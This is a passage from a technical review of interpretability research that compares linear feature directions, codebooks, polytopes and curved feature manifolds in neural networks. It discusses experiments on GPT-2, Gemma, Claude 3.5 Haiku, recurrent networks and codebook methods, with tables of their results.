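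### Synthetic activations and single directions

Building artificial states from known features is one way to separate these explanations. If a state is a sum of directions with thresholds, a sum of suitable dictionary entries should have a plateau around it, as a real state does.

Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, built synthetic states from sparse autoencoder entries. They first moved 1,000 real activation vectors towards different kinds of state. Moving towards another real state triggered a sudden change in the output sooner than moving in a random direction. Moving towards a synthetic state had much the same effect as moving towards a real one if the synthetic state had a realistic number of entries and those entries had realistic cosine similarities. The synthetic states resembled real ones less when used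 as starting points, with much less pronounced plateaus around even the most carefully structured of them.

Real states therefore have some property that these sums lack. It could be a specific combination of strengths, information that the autoencoder missed, or a position on a curved surface. The result does not favor codes over directions, since a sum of the right codes should also have a plateau. A cleaner experiment would start from a real state and change only one or two features, as Heimersheim and Mendel proposed.

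Experiments that compare directions need good controls. In their original report, Heimersheim and Mendel found that GPT-2 was more sensitive to movement towards other real states than to movement in random directions. Lee (2024) explained that the random directions were constructed by subtracting the starting state, so they partly pointed away from it. Heimersheim has since said that this may account for much of the difference. Using a better baseline, Lee and Heimersheim (2024) found in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* that autoencoder directions could have more or less effect than random ones, depending on the type of autoencoder and how many entries it kept active. Sparser autoencoders gave directions with larger effects.

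Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, came closest to a test along single feature directions. They used six models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters. Starting from the states for 30 short prompts at an early layer, they rotated each state towards a chosen direction and recorded how far they could go before the median response near the end of the network passed a threshold. Their main directions were steering vectors built from paired prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". They then did the same for mixtures of two directions and fitted

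$$\left(\frac{u_1}{s_1}\right)^p + \left(\frac{u_2}{s_2}\right)^p = 1.$$

Here $u_1$ and $u_2$ are the distances moved along the two directions when a mixture reaches the threshold, and $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the distances needed to reach it along each direction alone. If only the overall size of the movement matters, $p = 2$. If each feature has an independent threshold, $p$ is infinite.

For an even mixture of two equally sensitive directions, the formula implies a total distance of $2^{1/2 - 1/p}$ times the distance needed along one of them. With independent thresholds, the mixture would have to go 41% farther. The last column of this table applies the formula to the measured averages for Gemma-2-9B:

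| Directions | Mean *p* | 95% interval | Extra distance for an even mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differences between paired prompts | 2.42 | 2.29–2.62 | 6% |
| Sparse autoencoder entries | 2.28 | 2.14–2.47 | 4% |
| Directions chosen for their large effect | 2.21 | 2.01–2.42 | 3% |
| Differences between random prompts | 2.05 | 2.00–2.10 | under 1% |
| Principal components | 2.03 | 1.94–2.12 | under 1% |
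| Random | 2.03 | 2.00–2.07 | under 1% |

The difference between likely features and controls appeared in all six models and at four starting layers, and it disappeared as the researchers rotated the directions away from the features. But the difference is small. A network responds to an even mixture of two feature directions almost as it would if it had no special directions.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim argue that the true value of $p$ is higher, because their directions match the network's features imperfectly. In a small artificial network with known on–off features, $p$ was 3–3.4 for the true directions and 2.3–2.6 for directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to them. They also argue that a network with $p = 2$ could not favor more directions than it has dimensions, so superposition with error correction requires a higher value. In preliminary work, searching for directions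 with the highest $p$ turned up some that did not otherwise behave like features, so a high $p$ alone does not identify a feature.

These results support special directions with something like thresholds. That fits both the linear account and a sum of codes with one code per feature. It fits less well with codes for whole states, because $p$ would be 1 wherever a single flat boundary between two such codes cuts across both directions, although a region with many sides could give other values. Plateaus also appeared in Gemma-2-9B, so the exception that Janiak and colleagues reported may depend on the particular Gemma model or on the method.

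The most informative control would vary one feature within its natural range. Most of the short prompts in the 2026 experiment presumably lacked the feature being tested, so the researchers measured how much of it was needed to produce an effect, not what happened once it was present. A researcher could instead take texts that already involve fire, vary the strength of the fire direction from 0.2 to 0.9, and plot the response for each text separately. If features are on–off, each plot should show one jump. If the network suppresses noise but preserves degrees, the response should rise steadily above the threshold. If the response levels off, the plateau should appear only at the top. Running the same procedure on a network retrained with codebooks would show what real codes look like after several more layers.

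### Polytopes and their size

Another line of work derives regions from the network's weights. A ReLU neuron divides its input space with a flat boundary, and its output is zero on one side and a linear function of the input on the other. The boundaries of many neurons cut the space into *polytopes*, shapes with flat sides. The same neurons are active everywhere within a polytope, so the whole network multiplies any input there by the same matrix and adds the same offset.

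*Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) proposes using groups of neighboring polytopes as the units for describing a network. Each polytope has a *spline code*, a list with a 1 for every active neuron and a 0 for every inactive one. A spline code differs from a code in a codebook because the output still varies inside a polytope. Suppose a network computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)$. At $x = 0.2$ and $x = 0.8$, the first neuron is active and the second is not, so the spline code is 10 in both cases, but the outputs are 0.2 and 0.8. The network applies the same rule throughout this polytope, which is to output $x$. Polytopes therefore differ from stable regions, where the output itself is nearly constant.

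The researchers tested whether polytopes carry meaning in GPT-2 small and an image classifier. They clustered nearby activation vectors and found that most clusters had a single theme, such as DNA strings or a particular emotional state. Clustering the spline codes, which record only which neurons are active, also produced meaningful groups, so these codes preserve much of the information. But the directions they found with a standard factorization method also had largely consistent meanings, even though the directions crossed many polytopes.

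They also expected more polytope boundaries between images of different classes than between images of the same class. The trained image classifier showed this difference, which was small but grew towards the output. A third prediction, that scaling an activation vector would change the classification where boundaries were dense, held only partly. Boundaries were densest about halfway between the vector and zero, but scaling the vector up also changed the classification, in areas with few boundaries. The paper concludes that polytopes modify the account of features as directions without replacing it.

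Stable regions appear to be much larger than polytopes. Janiak and colleagues followed paths between two prompts in Qwen2-0.5B and counted how many gates (the units that switch parts of an MLP block on and off) in the last layer had changed sign by the end. A path usually crossed one stable-region boundary, but hundreds or thousands of these gates had changed sign. The model has about 117,000 gates across all its layers, so the path probably crossed far more polytope boundaries than the last-layer count shows. These polytopes are approximate because the model's gates are smooth.

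However, counting only at the two ends does not show where the changes occurred. In the last layer, nearly all of them could have come at the jump, where that layer's input changes most. In GPT-2 Large, Shinkle and Heimersheim counted the neurons that switched at each step and divided by the distance that the MLP block's input had moved. This density rose moderately at the plateau boundary in most layers, and did not rise for prompt pairs without a plateau. A stable region therefore probably contains many polytopes, and their boundaries are denser at its edge.

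The difference in size between polytopes and stable regions helps the codebook account. A codebook with one code per polytope would be unmanageable, since the number of polytopes can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. One code per stable region might be practical, but Janiak and colleagues did not estimate how many regions there are.

### From regions back to directions

The polytopes of a ReLU layer are closely related to the regions of a quantizer. A quantizer that picks the nearest code divides space into a *Voronoi diagram*, in which each point belongs to the closest center. A ReLU layer produces a *power diagram*, which adds an adjustment $\tau_q$ for each center $\mu_q$ and assigns a point $x$ to the region with the smallest value of

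$$\|x - \mu_q\|^2 - \tau_q.$$

The function $\mathrm{ReLU}(2x - 6)$ has two regions that meet at $x = 3$. Its slopes in these regions, 0 and 2, serve as their centers, or *centroids*. Subtracting adjustments of 0 and −8 from the squared distances to the centroids gives $x^2$ and $(x-2)^2 + 8$, which are equal at the boundary, as required. The second centroid lies outside its region because it describes the network's behavior there rather than the region's location.

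Later layers divide each region into smaller ones. *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (Walker, Roddenberry and colleagues, 2026) compares this process to k-means clustering at several levels.

Walker, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis*, use these centroids to redefine features. For any part of a network, let $J(x)$ be the Jacobian, a table of how much each output number changes per unit change in each input number. The centroid at $x$ is the sum of its rows:

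$$\mu(x) = J(x)^{\top}\mathbf{1}.$$

This is exact for networks built from ReLUs and approximate for transformers. The hypothesis is that features are linear directions in the space of centroids. The account starts from regions but still represents features as directions. These directions describe how the network transforms an input rather than where the activation vector lies.

The main motivation is that a probe can find information that the network doesn't use, as happened with the one-layer Othello model. Walker and colleagues tested this with images of clothing in ten colors. They trained five networks at each of six levels of correlation between color and type of clothing. Linear probes could recover the color from activation vectors even when it was irrelevant to the task, but could recover it from centroids only to the extent that it was relevant.

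They then used centroids in place of activation vectors in several standard methods. For the image model DINOv2, features from TopK autoencoders trained on centroids classified new images better than features from activation vectors. They also matched the features of DINOv2's successor, DINOv3, more closely. Many features from activation vectors had a best match with a cosine similarity of only about 0.4. In GPT-2 Large, they scored each neuron in one layer by how much changing it altered the centroids, and a neuron already known to predict the word "an" ranked at about the 99.8th percentile. In Llama-3.1-8B, they built probes from examples of likely and unlikely text, and the probes based on centroids separated true statements from false ones better than those based on activation vectors.

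The colored-clothing experiment is the most convincing because the researchers controlled whether the network needed the feature. The other experiments show that centroids are useful, but they don't compare directions with codes or test whether a feature's strength matters. Centroids can also be slow to extract. Walker and colleagues say that extracting them takes 10–15% longer than extracting activation vectors, which fits their image model, but on Llama it took 2,329 seconds, compared with 470 for activation vectors.

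Adding up the rows also loses information. If one output is $x$ and another is $-x$, the two rows cancel and the centroid is zero, although both outputs depend on $x$. Centroids computed across many layers can also miss features on plateaus. In the middle of a plateau, small changes have almost no effect on the output, so the Jacobian is close to zero, and the centroid may barely reflect a feature that would change the output after a larger movement.

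The hypothesis suggests how directions and steps might be related. Walker and colleagues prove that if the centroids of neighboring regions lie on a straight line, the boundaries between those regions are parallel. Many parallel boundaries close together could form the edge of a stable region, and the line through the centroids would give the direction that crosses it. But the centroids alone don't determine where the edge is. For example, $\mathrm{ReLU}(2x - 6)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(2x - 20)$ have the same two centroids, but their boundaries are at $x = 3$ and $x = 10$. The functions differ in the adjustments $\tau_q$, which Walker and colleagues leave for future work.

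## Continuous quantities and curved representations

Intermediate values of a continuous quantity are meaningful, as midnight is between Tuesday and Wednesday, whereas interpolating between the states for unrelated texts may produce states that match no text. A strict codebook allows only a limited number of values for a continuous quantity, and the simplest linear account puts all its values along one direction. Some networks instead represent the values along a *feature manifold*, a curve or surface that bends through several dimensions of activation space.

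### Days and months in a circle

Engels and colleagues searched GPT-2 and Mistral 7B for such shapes without choosing the concepts in advance. They took the dictionary of a sparse autoencoder, grouped entries with similar directions, and rebuilt activation vectors from one group at a time. In one of the 1,000 groups for GPT-2, the days of the week lay in order around a circle. Other groups had the same arrangement for months and for the years of the 20th century. Mistral had circles for days and months. Lee and colleagues list findings by other researchers, including spirals for numbers in three language models and for the periodic table in LLaMA 3 70B.

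A circle takes up two dimensions, but so do two unrelated features. Engels and colleagues therefore call a feature *reducible* if some rotation and shift splits it into parts $a$ and $b$ whose joint distribution has one of these forms:

$$p(a,b) = p(a)\,p(b) \qquad\text{or}\qquad p(a,b) = w\,p_1(a)\,\delta(b) + (1-w)\,p_2(a,b).$$

In the first form, the parts are independent, as latitude and longitude might be. In the second, $b$ is exactly zero in a share $w$ of cases, and those cases don't overlap with the rest. A set of dog breeds where only one is present at a time has this second form. A feature is *irreducible* if it has neither form.

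Real data never fit these forms exactly, so the researchers measured how close each group came. For the days, the two coordinates shared about 0.95 bits of information even at the rotation that made them most independent. However, 47.5% of the points lay within one narrow band, so the data partly fit the second form. Seven exact points would count as reducible, because a line through any two of them contains part of the distribution.

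To test whether models use the circles, Engels and colleagues asked questions such as what day is two days from Monday. Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 questions about days and 125 of 144 about months, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 answered only 8 and 10, although it has the circles too. The researchers trained a linear probe to map the state at the starting day to the point

$$\big(\cos(2\pi\alpha/7),\ \sin(2\pi\alpha/7)\big),$$

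where $\alpha$ is the number of the day. They then moved the state to another day's point and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average over all the questions. In early layers, this changed the answers almost as much as replacing the whole activation vector.

The autoencoder's plane worked nearly as well as the probe's and transferred better between layers. Each intervention's score is how far the original answer remained ahead of the new one, so negative scores are better. When the researchers applied the planes from Mistral's layer 8 at layer 6, the autoencoder's plane scored −2.32 and the probe's scored 0.03.

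This is good evidence against a single direction for days, but weak evidence against codes. The days form seven clusters with almost nothing between them, so seven codes would describe them well. The researchers also moved the state to points on a grid inside and outside the circle, and concluded that Mistral uses the angle to determine the day. A codebook that chooses codes by cosine similarity would also respond to the angle and ignore the distance from the center.

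Engels and colleagues gave Mistral phrases such as "very late on Monday" and found that the model's states for these phrases lay part of the way from the named day towards the next. They did not move the state to these intermediate points to test whether later layers treat late Monday differently from Monday.

### Covering a circle with points or directions

Suppose that a network uses every point on a circle of radius $r$, and a codebook has $N$ evenly spaced codes on it. The worst-placed points lie halfway between two codes, at an angle of $\pi/N$ from each. The straight-line distance across an angle $\theta$ is $2r\sin(\theta/2)$, so the largest error is

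$$2r\sin\!\left(\frac{\pi}{2N}\right).$$

Doubling the number of codes roughly halves this error but never removes it, whereas two coordinates describe every point exactly.

Recording a strength hardly helps if only one dictionary entry can be active, because the strength changes the vector's length and the missing information is in its angle. The largest error becomes $r\sin(\pi/N)$, almost the same as without a strength. If two entries can be active, three directions 120° apart are enough to represent every point on the circle exactly, because each point is a positive combination of the two directions nearest to it.

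| Description of a circle with radius 1 | Vectors in the list | Active at once | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codes | 7 | 1 | 0.445 |
| Codes | 100 | 1 | 0.031 |
| Directions with strengths | 7 | 1 | 0.434 |
| Directions with strengths | 3 | 2 | 0 |

A sparse autoencoder could use the compact solution in the last row, but Engels and colleagues argue that the sparsity penalty discourages this because most points would need two active entries. A large dictionary is likely to learn many entries around the circle instead, each for a narrow range of angles. The dictionary then *tiles* the curve with short pieces, much as a codebook does with points.

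### How a model counts characters

Character counts give a finer scale than days. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2025), Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic studied how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in text with a fixed line width. The model has to track how many characters the current line contains and predict a line break when the next word will not fit.

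A linear probe after the first layer predicted the count with an *R*² of 0.985, where 1 would be perfect. Such accuracy doesn't require the states to lie along a single direction. When the researchers averaged the states for each count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisting curve, and capturing 95% of its variation took six dimensions. A linear probe can still predict the count from a curve like this as long as the curve keeps advancing in one overall direction.

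Gurnee and colleagues explain the curve as a compromise. Giving each of 150 counts its own perpendicular direction would use too many dimensions, while a single direction would not separate neighboring counts well enough. A curve that bends through a few dimensions keeps nearby counts similar and separates the others more. It also suits the next computation, in which some attention heads rotate the curve for the current count to line it up with the curve for the line width at a particular offset. The match is then strongest when a certain number of characters remains.

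Ten features in a sparse dictionary of 10 million tiled this curve. One fired at about 35–55 characters and another at about 45–65, and the ranges grew wider at higher counts. Two or three features were active at a time, and their relative strengths closely reconstructed the points between them. Gurnee and colleagues regard the ten discrete features and the continuous curve as two descriptions of the same thing.

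The two descriptions are equivalent only if the features keep their strengths rather than being reduced to on or off. Ten on–off entries with overlapping ranges have 20 endpoints in total, so they can divide the 150 counts into at most 19 groups, or about eight characters per group. A separate set of probes trained to pick the exact count had a typical error of 5 characters, so the model's own count may be too noisy for the finer detail to matter.

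In a prompt whose last line had 42 characters, the researchers also replaced the average state for that count with the average for another, using only the six dimensions of the curve. This changed whether the model broke the line. The experiment shows that the model uses the curve, but a single prompt has only one point at which the decision should switch, so the result fits both a set of codes and a continuous count. Varying the length of the next word would distinguish the two. If the count is continuous, each extra letter should move the switching point by one character, whereas with a short list of codes, the switching points for several word lengths should coincide.

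T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) reports similar curves in several open models. In Llama 3.1 8B, three dimensions captured 97.1% of the variation in the averages. The 20 dictionary entries that varied most with position had peaks spread across nearly the whole line. These results are correlational. All the lines were 150 characters wide, and in the stronger models the curve went around once in about 155 steps, so its shape may partly reflect the chosen width.

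### What autoencoders make of a manifold

Ten entries for one curve is a tidy result. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, tested whether autoencoders usually do this well. They model an activation vector as a sum of points from a few manifolds,

$$x = \sum_{i \in S} f_i(m_i),$$

where $S$ is the set of manifolds in use, $m_i$ is a position on manifold $i$, and $f_i$ places that position in activation space. If every manifold is a straight ray from zero, this is the ordinary linear account.

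An autoencoder *captures* a manifold if the same small group of entries reconstructs all of it, as the three directions do for the circle. It *shatters* the manifold if different entries reconstruct separate parts. *Dilution* is the intermediate case, in which many redundant entries overlap and no small group is enough to reconstruct the whole manifold. A codebook with one active code can only shatter a manifold.

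The researchers first built artificial vectors from 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and spirals, in 128 dimensions. A TopK autoencoder with 512 entries captured the shapes best when about four entries were active. Unrelated shapes shared entries when fewer were active, and the shapes became diluted when more were. Like feature splitting, capture therefore depends partly on the researcher's choice of $k$, the number of active entries.

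They then trained five types of autoencoder on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B and kept only those that explained more than 85% of the variation in its activations. For manifolds such as temperature, age, color and the days of the week, they added entries one at a time and measured how much of each shape the selected entries could reconstruct. Reconstruction kept improving well after the number of entries exceeded the number of dimensions the shape occupied, so the autoencoders were diluting each manifold across many entries. In the manifold for calendar years, many entries followed the last digit and fired once every ten years, while others followed the decade.

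Bhalla and colleagues use this to explain why autoencoders from different training runs learn different features. A curve has no natural set of pieces, so each run can divide it differently. They found only a weak match between autoencoders when they compared individual directions, but a strong one when they compared how the autoencoders arranged the points on one manifold. This account is convincing for features that lie on manifolds, but it does little to explain unstable features that don't.

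Researchers also have to put the fragments back together. Engels and colleagues did this by grouping entries with similar directions, but Bhalla and colleagues found that this failed to separate entries for colors, days and temperature. Grouping entries by whether they tended to fire together or exclude one another worked better, though that comparison used only three entries for each of the three manifolds.

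They also steered the model along the manifolds by computing the average state for each range of values and moving the model's state in small steps between neighboring averages. The probabilities of words such as "cold", "warm" and "hot" changed smoothly. This appears to conflict with the plateaus between unrelated prompts, but they steered at layer 19, which leaves only 13 of the model's 32 layers to turn a gradual change into an abrupt one. The neighboring values may also be similar enough to share a stable region. Repeating the experiment at an early layer would test both explanations if it compared a path from Monday to Thursday through the days between with a path straight across the circle.

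### Choosing whole subspaces

If concepts occupy several dimensions, a dictionary could contain small subspaces instead of single directions. *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, by Fel, Kowal and Byun, describes such a method from Goodfire, the interpretability company behind the manifold study. A *block-sparse featurizer* divides its entries into blocks. The basic version computes a number for every entry, treats the numbers in each block as a vector, and keeps the $k$ blocks with the greatest Euclidean length. With $k = 1$ and the blocks (3, 4), (1, 0) and (0.5, −2), the lengths are 5, 1 and 2.06, so it keeps (3, 4) and sets the rest to zero. It has no ReLU, so the numbers in a block can be negative and one block can cover a whole circle.

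This combines the two accounts. The choice of block is discrete, like the choice of a code, and the position within the block is continuous.

On artificial sums of known manifolds, block-sparse featurizers recovered the shapes better than a standard autoencoder did, even when the autoencoder could use its best set of directions for each shape. The researchers then trained the featurizers on two image models, DINOv3 and Stable Diffusion XL. In DINOv3, one block responded to arches, and the position within the block changed smoothly from an arch's base to its top. In Stable Diffusion XL, moving through one block produced pretzels with different twists.

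InceptionV1, an older image model, has neurons that each detect curves at a particular angle. Fel and colleagues found one block that covered all the angles. It also contained repeating patterns, including one that is the same for a curve and for that curve rotated by 180°. Some of the known neurons follow this pattern, which explains why they respond at two opposite angles.

The researchers also estimated how many dimensions a concept needs. They gave each block 16 dimensions and measured how many it effectively used. Across 32,000 concepts in DINOv3, most used between two and four, and few used more. They suggest this is because images show three-dimensional scenes, so the estimate may not apply to language models. The estimate may also be too high, because two simple features that often appear together could share a block. Applying the test for irreducible features to each block would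 show how often this happens.

### Position stored as magnitude

The curves described so far fit into subspaces that a researcher can read and change separately. *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás, Manning and colleagues, 2024) describes a case where this fails. The researchers trained a GRU, a type of recurrent network, to read up to nine random tokens and repeat them. With 30 possible tokens and nine positions, there are 270 combinations, but the smaller networks had only 48 or 64 dimensions.

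These networks store each token in nearly the same direction wherever it occurs, and store its position as a size. Suppose that token *a* is (1, 0), token *b* is (0, 1), and the first three positions have scales of 1, 0.1 and 0.01. The sequence *a, b, a* becomes

$$1\,(1,0) + 0.1\,(0,1) + 0.01\,(1,0) = (1.01,\ 0.1).$$

The largest part is *a*, so the network outputs *a* and subtracts (1, 0). This leaves (0.01, 0.1), in which *b* is largest. Subtracting (0, 0.1) leaves (0.01, 0), which is *a* again. The researchers compare this to peeling an onion.

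The state is still a sum of token directions, but no separate direction represents the fact that the third token is *a*. The coefficient 1.01 combines the first and third positions, so reading the third requires first removing the others. Codes chosen by cosine similarity do worse. They can't distinguish the sequences *a* and *a, a*, because the states (1, 0) and (1.1, 0) point in the same direction. Choosing codes by distance would solve this, but a codebook with one code per sequence would need about 20 trillion codes for sequences of nine tokens.

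Csordás and colleagues tested three ways of changing one or more stored tokens. The first two replaced a subspace, either for each position or for each pair of neighboring tokens. The third added the difference between the new and old tokens' vectors, multiplied by a learned scale for the position. These are the percentages of cases in which the network then produced the intended sequence:

| Hidden size | Subspace per position | Subspace per pair | Scaled token |
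|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0 | 1 | 83 |
| 64 | 0 | 1 | 87 |
| 128 | 1 | 54 | 89 |
| 256 | 18 | 97 | 91 |
| 512 | 91 | 100 | 95 |
| 1,024 | 100 | 100 | 94 |

Success in the last column is not enough to show that a network uses the onion scheme, because that intervention also works on large networks that have separate subspaces. The stronger evidence for the small networks is that the other two interventions fail on them. In addition, neither a linear probe nor an ordinary non-linear probe could decode the whole sequence at once from the 64-dimensional networks, while a probe that removed each token before reading the next was about 98% accurate.

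Unlike in the two-dimensional example, a token's direction in the trained networks can change somewhat with its position, because the intervention uses a different scale for each number in the state. The scheme suits only tasks that need the tokens in order, and it is no longer the only solution in larger networks. Csordás and colleagues suspect that large language models might use something similar, because these models also have many more features than dimensions, but did not test any.

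### When the input leaves the state uncertain

Probabilities are also continuous quantities. In the finite-state experiment on codebooks, the digits always determined the current state, so a list of states was enough. In a *hidden Markov model*, the observed symbols depend on a hidden state that they don't fully reveal, so the best possible predictor has to track the probability of each state.

Take a machine that is in state A or B. It prints 1 with a probability of 90% in A and 10% in B, and after each symbol it switches state with a probability of 20%. Let $b$ be the probability that the machine is in A before it prints. After it prints a 1, Bayes' rule and the chance of a switch give

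$$b_{\text{new}} = 0.2 + 0.6 \cdot \frac{0.9\,b}{0.1 + 0.8\,b}.$$

A single 1 raises $b$ from its starting value of 0.5 to 0.74. After two symbols, $b$ is 0.78 for 11, 0.66 for 01, 0.34 for 10 and 0.22 for 00. Every longer history gives its own value. In the long run, $b$ lies between 0.63 and 0.78 if the last symbol was 1, and between 0.22 and 0.37 if it was 0. The symbol before that splits each range into two smaller ones with a gap between them, and each earlier symbol splits the ranges again in the same way. The possible values therefore form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at ever smaller scales.

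Engels and colleagues describe a 2024 study in which Shai and colleagues predicted a fractal of this kind in a transformer trained on a hidden Markov model, and then found it. No finite codebook can reproduce the fractal at every scale, but one can still predict well. In the example above, using four codes for the last two symbols instead of the exact probability would increase the prediction loss by at most about 0.003 bits per symbol. If a network keeps much finer distinctions than these, the extra detail barely improves its next prediction.

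Codes become less practical as the number of hidden states grows. If a codebook rounds every probability to the nearest tenth and has one code for each possible belief, it needs 11 codes for two states, 66 for three and 92,378 for ten. A continuous representation needs one, two and nine dimensions, respectively.

It is less clear whether language models represent uncertainty this way, since Shai and colleagues worked with a toy process. Bhalla and colleagues cite 2026 work by Karkada and colleagues that links the shape of a manifold to uncertainty about a concept's value. They also cite *The Shape of Beliefs*, in which Sarfati and colleagues studied the geometry of language models' probability estimates. A codebook could describe such estimates coarsely. To refute the codebook description, researchers would have to show that small changes in a stored probability change the model's predictions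 by the right amount.

### "Linear" in a wider sense

Supporters of the linear account can reply that circular and other curved representations are linear too. In a note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah separated the claim that features have one dimension from the claim that they behave linearly. He regards the second as more important, and defines linearity to mean that features combine by addition and that a feature's vector is multiplied by a larger number as the feature becomes more intense. A circle representing the days of the week can have both properties. A vector in the circle's plane is added to the rest of the state, and each day is a direction in which that vector can be longer or shorter. Engels and colleagues accept this, and say that their title denies only that all features have one dimension.

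The defence is fair, and it keeps much of the linear account's usefulness. Someone who wants to detect only Tuesday can still use one direction. The defence also settles some apparent disagreements. Bhalla and colleagues, for example, count the same curves as evidence against the linear hypothesis because they define the hypothesis more narrowly.

However, the wider sense makes weaker predictions. If a feature can have any number of dimensions, a researcher could treat the whole layer as one feature, and addition would hold trivially because there would be no other feature to add. The claim therefore needs a limit on dimensions, such as the two to four that Fel and colleagues found in images, and a test that the features are irreducible.

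Seven separate points on a circle and a continuous circle both fit into a plane that adds to the rest of the state, so this additive description leaves the form of each manifold open. Olah suggests that continuity would favor treating a manifold as a single feature, giving the example of midnight on Tuesday lying between Tuesday and Wednesday. Engels and colleagues tested for this kind of continuity with phrases about early and late times.

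The onion networks do contradict the wider sense. In that sense, making a token's vector ten times longer should make the token more intense, but in these networks it moves the token to a different position in the sequence. Olah wrote that if representations are not linear even in this sense, "it's back to the drawing board". So far, the clear examples come from small recurrent networks.

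## Comparing the two descriptions on the same unmodified network

The recurrent networks with onion representations learned them through ordinary training, but Tamkin and colleagues had to retrain their networks to use codes. This is the main objection to their evidence, because a code for fire in the retrained network may not correspond to anything in the original.

### Codebooks in a frozen network

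Tamkin and colleagues also tried codebooks on networks whose weights they held fixed. In one version, they trained the codes to improve the network's predictions. In the other, they trained the codes only to reconstruct activation vectors. The codebooks were on the attention heads in every case. The figures are the percentage of valid transitions for the finite-state network and next-token accuracy for the language models:

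| Network | No codebooks | Codebooks, network retrained | Frozen network, codes trained for prediction | Frozen network, codes trained for reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories, 1 layer | 56.2 | 57.9 | 47.1 | 51.7 |
| Finite-state, 4 layers | 96.8 | 96.4 | 58.5 | 43.4 |
| WikiText-103, 24 layers | 50.5 | 46.2 | 31.2 | 28.4 |

The TinyStories figure without codebooks is for the model before any further training, and the WikiText-103 figure without codebooks is for a model trained further on the same articles.

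Performance fell sharply when codebooks were added with the weights frozen. The original networks may lack codes, but accumulated error could also explain the drop. The 24-layer model had codebooks at every layer, so each layer after the first received input that earlier codebooks had already distorted. A relative loss of 2.4% per layer would compound to the whole drop from 50.5% to 28.4%. In the one-layer model, where errors cannot build up across layers, the codes trained for reconstruction lowered performance by only 4.5 points.

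The training may also have gone badly. In the one-layer model, codes trained for prediction did 4.7 points worse than codes trained for reconstruction, even though training for prediction could have found the same codes. Tamkin and colleagues say they did not tune each version exhaustively. The frozen results are therefore a lower limit on what codes can do. Even the worst finite-state result, 43.4%, is far above the 10% expected from choosing the next state at random.

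Retraining recovered most of the lost accuracy, but it could have done so by changing how the network stores its features. Suppose the original network represented the size of a fire by the strength of its activation along one direction. Retraining could replace this with one code for small fires and another for large ones, or move the information about size into an MLP block, where no codebook is applied. Either way, the retrained network would predict well and contain readable fire codes, even though the original had only the direction.

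Running the same texts through both networks would help show whether retraining kept an existing division or created a new one. If the original network's activation vectors form two separate groups, one for texts where the retrained network uses the fire code and one for the rest, retraining probably kept an existing division. If the original's vectors are spread evenly across the boundary between those texts, retraining probably created the division.

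### Codes for an unmodified network

The objection does not apply if researchers leave the network alone and fit codes to its activation vectors, as they do with sparse autoencoders. The strongest comparison of this kind is *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models*, which appeared in 2025 and in revised form in 2026. Its method, CLVQ-VAE, starts with a word's activation vector $x$ at a lower layer and adjusts it slightly:

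$$z = (1-\alpha)\,x + \alpha\,\mathrm{LN}(Wx + b), \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 0.5.$$

LN rescales its input to a standard size, and training sets $\alpha$, $W$ and $b$. The method then replaces $z$ with the nearest of 400 codes, measured by distance rather than angle. During training, it instead picks at random among the five nearest codes, favoring the closer ones, which keeps more codes in use. A six-layer transformer decoder uses the codes for the whole text to predict the model's activation vectors four layers higher.

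The researchers applied this to BERT, RoBERTa, LLaMA 2 7B and Qwen2.5-3B on three tasks: classifying film reviews as positive or negative, online comments as toxic or not, and news stories by topic. They fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa for these tasks but did not train any of the four models to work with codes.

To test whether a code mattered, they found the word that contributed most to the model's classification of a text and took that word's code $c$. They then removed the code's direction from the vector $s$ that represents the whole text:

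$$s' = s - \frac{s \cdot c}{\|c\|^2}\,c.$$

Finally, they measured how much this reduced the accuracy of a probe trained on the unaltered vectors. For sparse autoencoders, they removed the directions of the ten most active entries together. The table gives the percentage by which accuracy fell, with the largest fall in each row in bold. The single-layer methods reconstruct the same layer instead of a higher one.

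| Task and model | CLVQ-VAE | Single-layer codebook | Cross-layer autoencoder | Single-layer autoencoder | Clustering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, RoBERTa | **93.2** | 92.8 | 50.3 | 74.7 | 28.6 |
| Reviews, BERT | 35.6 | 7.6 | **43.5** | 10.6 | 6.0 |
| Reviews, LLaMA | 13.3 | 11.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | **14.1** |
| Reviews, Qwen | **30.0** | 29.6 | 0.7 | 1.9 | 22.8 |
| Comments, RoBERTa | 32.8 | 1.1 | −0.6 | −0.7 | **38.3** |
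| Comments, BERT | **18.0** | 10.2 | 7.3 | 0.0 | 15.8 |
| Comments, LLaMA | 5.9 | **9.6** | 0.3 | 0.3 | 7.5 |
| Comments, Qwen | **30.1** | 28.8 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 23.6 |
| News, RoBERTa | **86.4** | 86.1 | 54.9 | 81.8 | 46.7 |
| News, BERT | 13.0 | 10.0 | 55.2 | **64.4** | 10.5 |
| News, LLaMA | 1.6 | 1.8 | −0.1 | 0.0 | **4.7** |
| News, Qwen | 15.1 | **19.3** | −0.2 | 0.3 | 15.0 |

CLVQ-VAE had the largest effect in five of the twelve cases, more than any other method. The autoencoders had the largest effect in only two, but on news stories in BERT, the single-layer autoencoder reduced accuracy by 64.4%, compared with 13.0% for CLVQ-VAE. Removing the autoencoders' directions had almost no effect in LLaMA and Qwen. The researchers suggest that autoencoders split each concept across many entries.

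### What removing a code's direction can show

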